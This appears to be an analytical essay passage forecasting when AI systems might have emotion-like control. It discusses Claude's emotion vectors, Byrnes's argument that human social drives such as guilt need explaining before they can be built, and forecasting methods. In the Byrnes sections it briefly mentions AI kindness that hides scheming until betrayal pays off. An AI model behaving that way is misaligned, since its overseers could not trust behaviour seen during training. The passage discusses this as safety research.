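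Developers who want a more persistent state can store it outside the language model. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a crowd simulation in which a language model controls each agent. For every agent, the software stores two numbers from −1 to 1, one for how pleasant the agent's state is and one for how aroused it is. It also stores a list of the six most recent events the agent noticed, covering about 15 to 20 seconds. The software updates the numbers and the list as the simulation runs, and inserts the recent events into the agent's next prompt.

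### How closely do these systems match animals?

The table compares the main systems with the definition and the three grades of replication.

| System | Set by an evaluation | Changes priorities and actions | Changes attention | Lasts | Evidence that it works | Grade of replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kismet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working robot | Some of the same effects |
| Gros's agent | Yes | Yes, between activities | No | Yes, as a running average | Equations only | One of the same effects |
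| Borotschnig's controller | Yes | Yes | Not in the basic version | Yes, with the optional mood | Worked example and code | Same effects, with an organisation borrowed from psychology |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Only by way of the text | Steering experiments | Some of the same effects |

Machines have therefore had a crude form of emotion-like control since the 1990s. Claude's version can evaluate a much wider range of situations, including the danger in an overdose or an eviction notice, but whether it meets the whole definition depends on the missing evidence about attention. Kismet's builder wrote the rule that made its drives affect its attention, whereas Anthropic's researchers have to run experiments to find out what their model's states do.

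None of these systems is close to the third grade, an exact copy, and only Borotschnig's is a serious attempt at the second. Claude's vectors have some of the structure of human emotions. They differ from one another mainly along a dimension that correlates with how pleasant people rate each emotion (0.81), and next along one that correlates with how intense people rate it (0.66). But Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of emotion words might give the same result. The correlations show that Claude's emotion concepts resemble people's, but they are little evidence of whether its mechanism resembles a brain's. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether anyone can learn about emotion in biological brains from such models.

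Guilt is the clearest example of how far training can get without a theory, because nobody can yet write a control rule for it. One of Claude's 171 vectors is for "guilty", which Anthropic's researchers computed by averaging activations from stories. The vector makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. To do what guilt does in people, it would also have to make Claude more likely to admit and correct a mistake. Researchers could test this by steering Claude with the vector after it has made a mistake.

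## How should the lag enter a forecast of emotion-like control?

Forecasters who give a single date for emotion-like control in machines have to decide how much of it a machine must have. Claude already has internal states that affect its choices, but researchers haven't shown that those states last or redirect its attention, and nobody can yet write a rule for guilt. Lasting states, redirected attention and guilt each need a separate forecast, because the lack of an explanation may delay some of them by decades and others hardly at all.

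### Three targets and how to test them

The first target is an internal state that influences behaviour. To test for it, researchers would find a state that varies with how a system evaluates its situation, then change that state without changing the input. The system passes if its behaviour shifts in the expected direction and a random change of the same size has much less effect. Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude come close to this test, so engineers have probably reached this target already.

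The second target is a lasting state that reorganises the whole system. Researchers could trigger the state with a brief event, delete every record of the event that the system can read, and then give the system unrelated tasks. The system passes if the state stays active for a period fixed in advance, if the system's attention, priorities and actions all change in ways that fit the state, and if switching the state off reverses those changes. Kismet might pass a lenient version of this test, but it could do so little that there was hardly anything to reorganise. A useful forecast should therefore specify a system that can do many kinds of work, and tasks that its developers did not use to create the state.

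The third target is a working version of human social drives, such as compassion and guilt. Researchers have to distinguish having a drive from knowing about it, since a con artist may understand guilt very well. They could let a system harm someone by mistake in a way that nobody else seems able to detect, and make admitting it conflict with the system's other goals. The system passes if it usually admits the harm and tries to repair it, and still does so after months of learning from new experience. Switching off the supposed drive should also stop this behaviour without making the system worse at describing what a guilty person would do.

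All three tests require only the loosest grade of replication. Someone who wants a machine's guilt to be organised in the same way as a person's needs a stricter grade, and should expect to wait longer for an explanation.

### Adding up the years

A theory-first forecast is a sum:

wait = years to explain + years to build

If neuroscientists need 20 years to explain guilt and engineers then need five to build it, the wait is 25 years. But engineers often start before the explanation is finished. If they can do three years of their work before then, the wait falls to 22 years.

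The sum is much more misleading when there are other routes to the same result, because the wait is then the length of the quickest one:

wait = shortest of (explaining and building, deliberate trial, training)

If engineers could produce emotion-like control in 12 years by deliberate trial or in 8 years by training, the wait is 8 years, whether explaining the mechanism takes 20 years or 200.

Uncertainty makes the difference larger. Suppose two independent routes each have an even chance of taking five years or 25, so each takes 15 years on average. There is a three-in-four chance that at least one takes five years, so the first success comes after an average of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 25 = 10 years. A forecaster who looked at either route alone would expect to wait five years longer.

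### What the other routes add

The chances below are invented and apply to reaching the second target within ten years. Engineers have a 15 per cent chance of building the state from a theory of emotion, a 40 per cent chance of finding a design by deliberate trial, and a 50 per cent chance of getting one through training, whether or not they aim for it.

If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 25 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75 per cent. If they are fully dependent, the two less likely routes succeed only when training also succeeds, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 50 per cent.

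The truth probably lies between these figures, because faster computers or more researchers would help with every route. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research goes quickly or slowly over the ten years:

| | Theory | Trial | Training | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research goes quickly | 25% | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Research goes slowly | 5% | 15% | 15% | 31% |
| Average | 15% | 40% | 50% | 64% |

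Each route has the same average chance as before, but the overall chance is 64 per cent instead of 75.

The same figures show how much an explanation matters. The 15 per cent for theory could be a 30 per cent chance that scientists explain the mechanism in time, multiplied by a 50 per cent chance that engineers then build it. If the routes are independent, the chance of reaching the target is 70 per cent without the explanation and 85 per cent with it. On Allen and Greaves's argument, those chances would be 0 and 50 per cent. A forecaster can account for the lag by estimating the chance of reaching the target with and without an explanation, instead of adding a fixed number of years.

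### Why Byrnes thinks social drives need an explanation

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), makes the most detailed case that engineers will have to understand human social drives before machines can have them. An AGI could do the full range of intellectual work people do, and a brain-like one would use the same learning methods as the human brain.

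*Two subsystems*, part of a series Byrnes last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex and the amygdala. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome specifies in advance. Among other things, it sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's brainstem rewards high social status, so similar learning methods produce very different behaviour.

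Developers of a brain-like AGI would have to write a reward function to do the same job. Byrnes sorts the drives they could put into it into three groups:

| Drives | Examples | Will future AGIs have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Those that general intelligence requires | Curiosity, and perhaps an urge to attend to people and language | Yes |
| All other human drives | Compassion, guilt, loyalty, disgust, hunger | Only if someone works out how they operate and persuades developers to install them |
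| Drives that no animal has | Increasing a company's bank balance | Yes, unless someone talks developers out of it |

The first group may be easy to build. AI researchers have already given programs a form of curiosity. Byrnes thinks an AGI would need it mainly at the start of training, because a system that knows a lot will look for information whenever that helps it reach its goals. To make a system attend to language, developers would need only a fairly accurate speech recogniser, which they already have. Byrnes says a competent researcher might get this group right after a couple of tries, though it could also prove very hard.

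He puts social instincts in the second group because some people function without the usual ones. High-functioning sociopaths can answer questions about ethics correctly and carry out elaborate plans, but ethics doesn't motivate them. If general intelligence doesn't require compassion, developers can build an AGI without waiting for anyone to explain compassion.

Byrnes also argues that social drives won't appear by themselves. His example in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start to care about justice. A good upbringing wouldn't be enough either. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and these stories often end in terrible injuries.

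One of his proposals is therefore to work out how human social instincts operate, improve them and install them in an AGI. He thinks the circuits behind compassion and behind pleasure in other people's misfortune are separate, so developers could strengthen one and weaken the other. According to *Conclusion*, the last post in the series, an explanation of these instincts should cover what activates each relevant circuit, what signals the circuit then sends, and how those signals lead, after years of learning, to moral thoughts and behaviour.

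Byrnes doubts that anyone will complete this work. He says a more realistic hope is to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour. If that is enough, engineers could start much sooner, because they would need a much less complete explanation than his phrase "figure out exactly how they work" suggests. Byrnes has sketched how compassion and the urge to follow norms might work, and he calls the sketch huge progress in *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025. He published it just before that year began, then turned from neuroscience to the problem of applying it. But the sketch is a hypothesis that experimenters still have to test.

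### What Byrnes's 5 to 25 years refers to

Byrnes's timetable puts theory before engineering and adds up his estimates for each step. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he divides the work into explaining the learning part of the brain, explaining the rest well enough for AGI, and building the machine.

He says that explaining the learning part could take five, 20 or even 100 years. He thinks this is easier than the brain's complexity suggests, because a learning method is far simpler than what it learns. Gradient descent, the rule that adjusts a network's weights, fits on one line, while the trained network may contain billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Explaining enough of the steering part might take a few attempts or many years, and building would probably add "only a couple years".

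Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between 2031 and 2051 counting from January 2026, though he says it could come sooner or later.

Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years applies to an AGI with the drives that intelligence requires, and probably some that no animal has. It is not a forecast for human-like emotions such as compassion or guilt. He expects most developers to ignore those until AGIs are running and only then to look for ways to build them, possibly without success.

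Byrnes's argument also depends on a disputed picture of the brain, in which the cortex learns from scratch. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, calls this picture a remarkable synthesis of the literature. But Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject its claim about the cortex. If they are right, some of the machinery for guilt may be built into the cortex, and a full account of the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave it out.

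Engineers might also find social drives without a theory, as natural selection did. They could try many reward functions and keep those that produced kind behaviour. But Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that lasting kindness looks the same during training as kindness that will end when betrayal becomes advantageous. Engineers who can't distinguish a near miss from a success have little to guide their next attempt, so a 40 per cent chance for deliberate trial looks too high for the third target unless someone develops a reliable test.

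### Does human text already supply social drives?

Language models learn from text written by people with social drives, so they may pick up something similar without anyone explaining or installing it. Claude's "guilty" vector came from training of this kind. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues more broadly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the way people form values is not very complex and relies on much the same principles as deep learning. If so, developers could get human-like values from a suitable training process without first mapping the hypothalamus.

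Byrnes accepts much of this for current language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), he agrees that they seem mostly nice and that their niceness is usually not a cover for scheming. He writes that because such a model learns by imitating human text, human-like desires and habits "come along for the ride".

He thinks this explains nearly all of what language models can do. In a partly made-up example, training on text raises the chance that a model correctly answers a hard mathematical question from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1 per cent. Further training on people's preferences raises it to 1 per cent, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 per cent. Training on text accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement, measured in powers of ten.

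But he expects a brain-like AGI to learn its behaviour from rewards instead of by imitation. When a person without social drives sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream, they learn that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream, but they don't start wanting to queue unless they already want ice cream. By the same reasoning, a brain-like AGI could read everything written about guilt and learn only how guilty people behave.

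This reply is fairly convincing about the system Byrnes has in mind, but it doesn't show that future AI will be that kind of system. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, December 2026) still described the brain's learning algorithm as different from language models and more powerful. If developers reach AGI by extending language models, the drives those models pick up from human text may matter a great deal. Byrnes warns that even then, more training by reward could weaken these drives, because it selects for whatever works.

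With the invented figures from earlier, this dispute could change a forecast for the third target from 75 per cent to 15. Someone who agrees with Pope might keep all three routes, while someone who agrees with Byrnes and sees no way to test for real kindness would keep only theory. A convincing test of whether Claude's guilt survives long training by reward would therefore help a forecaster more than most discoveries about the hypothalamus.

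### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster can also start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest how long the next one will take. The choice can easily change the answer by decades. For the second target, suppose the clock starts in 2023, when Nair and colleagues described the slow signal associated with aggression in mice:

| Reference class | Lag in years | Implied date |
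|---|---|---|
| AI algorithms that preceded their brain counterparts | Negative | No need to wait |
| Fission reactor | Nearly 4 | 2027 |
| US patents that directly cite a paper | 6.66 | About 2030 |
| Drugs, from rapid growth of research on the target | 36 | 2059 |
| Laser | 43 | 2066 |

None of these dates is a serious forecast, because each applies a single lag to something new. Several of the lags also leave out discoveries that nobody ever used.

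Forecasters should look for cases that resemble the target in what makes an invention quick or slow, more than for cases that share its subject, such as the other discoveries about the brain they often choose. The factors that affect speed include how closely the device has to copy the original, how fast people can test a new version, whether a near miss is visible, and whether anyone has a strong reason to build it. Forecasters should also choose the cases before looking at their lags, so they aren't tempted to keep the ones that give the expected answer.

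By these standards, the second target is most like the AI algorithms. Engineers can build the state in software, test versions quickly and use any design that has the right effect. The match is imperfect because some of those mechanisms worked in machines first, which led neuroscientists to look for them in brains. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that engineers don't need a theory of the state to build it, but not that they will build it soon.

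The third target, a guilt-like drive, looks more like drug development. A drug developer may find a promising compound within a few years, then spend many more testing whether it helps people. Engineers who thought they had built a guilt-like drive would also need long tests, because a system might behave well for months without having the drive. But companies have a strong reason to sell drugs, and it isn't clear that they want a product with a drive to confess.

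If two reference classes seem equally suitable and give chances of 70 and 20 per cent, the forecaster can average them to get 45 per cent. This is a sensible hedge, although it will be too low or too high if one of the classes is right.

### Todd's review of recent AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, faced this problem in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts underestimated progress.

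Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. He also says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as much progress as one from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. If a score of 2 per cent doubles every six months, it reaches 32 per cent in two years. A forecaster who expected it to gain two percentage points every six months would predict only 10 per cent.

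Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among the least accurate, as was the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

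In other reviews, the forecast errors are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several benchmarks. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. They expected 60 per cent on a test of computer use, where the result was 72.6, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was about 20 points too low. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated the actual pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. By July 2026 their estimate was about 75 per cent.

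These results are a reason to raise forecasts of what AI can do, but a weaker reason to raise forecasts of emotion-like control. The forecasts that were too low concerned test scores and revenue, which developers and companies were trying to increase. No widely used test measures whether a state lasts or reorganises a system, and few developers are trying to produce such a state. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and the wider economy by now.

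The review is most relevant to the second target. Faster progress will give developers systems that work for longer and pursue more goals at once, and a state that reorders priorities is more useful to such systems. The review is less relevant to social drives. If Byrnes is right, AI could improve faster than anyone expects and still have no compassion, because its developers would be improving other things.

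### When AI does the research

AI that does research could shorten both parts of the theory-first sum, but probably by different amounts. Mathematics is a favourable case because nobody has to wait for an experiment. Explaining an emotion takes recordings from animals and studies of people, and a mouse learns no faster because an AI designed the experiment. If AI speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest alone:

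new wait = old wait × (share that can't go faster + share that can ÷ speed-up)

Suppose explaining guilt would take 20 years without AI, and building a machine version would take another five. If half of the 20 years goes to experiments that can't go faster, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast, the explanation takes 20 × (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 11 years. If building is entirely software work and also goes ten times as fast, it takes six months, so the total falls from 25 years to 11.5.

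AI research may speed up deliberate trial more than theory. If trial would have taken 12 years and every part of it can go ten times as fast, it would now take just over a year. The theory route, which used to take about twice as long as trial, would now take almost ten times as long. The earlier search model gives the same result, because more trials a year make it less worthwhile to wait for a theory. AI research could therefore make negative lags more common even while explanations arrive sooner.

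These figures make the advantage for social drives look larger than it is. Someone still has to watch a system for months to see whether its kindness lasts, and computing power limits how many large models developers can train. AI also can't shorten a delay that exists because nobody has decided to install a drive.

### Published forecasts and the separate question of consciousness

Nobody seems to have published a forecast in this form for any of the three targets. The closest is Byrnes's range for brain-like AGI, which leaves out the social drives. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work can't substitute for one, because AI could do so with or without a lasting emotional state.

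Forecasts of when machines will become conscious shouldn't stand in for forecasts of when they will have emotion-like control. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be conscious whether or not it had human social instincts, so on his view consciousness could arrive without guilt. Borotschnig's controller is an attempt at emotion-like control without consciousness. None of the three tests would settle whether a machine feels anything.

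AI systems may soon help with forecasts like these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters do on less common questions, including conditional ones (how likely one event is if another happens).

Two conditional questions would measure how much the lag matters. The first is how likely a machine is to pass the guilt test by 2036 if neuroscientists have explained guilt by 2034, and the second is how likely that is if they haven't. Forecasters who accept Allen and Greaves's argument should put the second chance close to zero.
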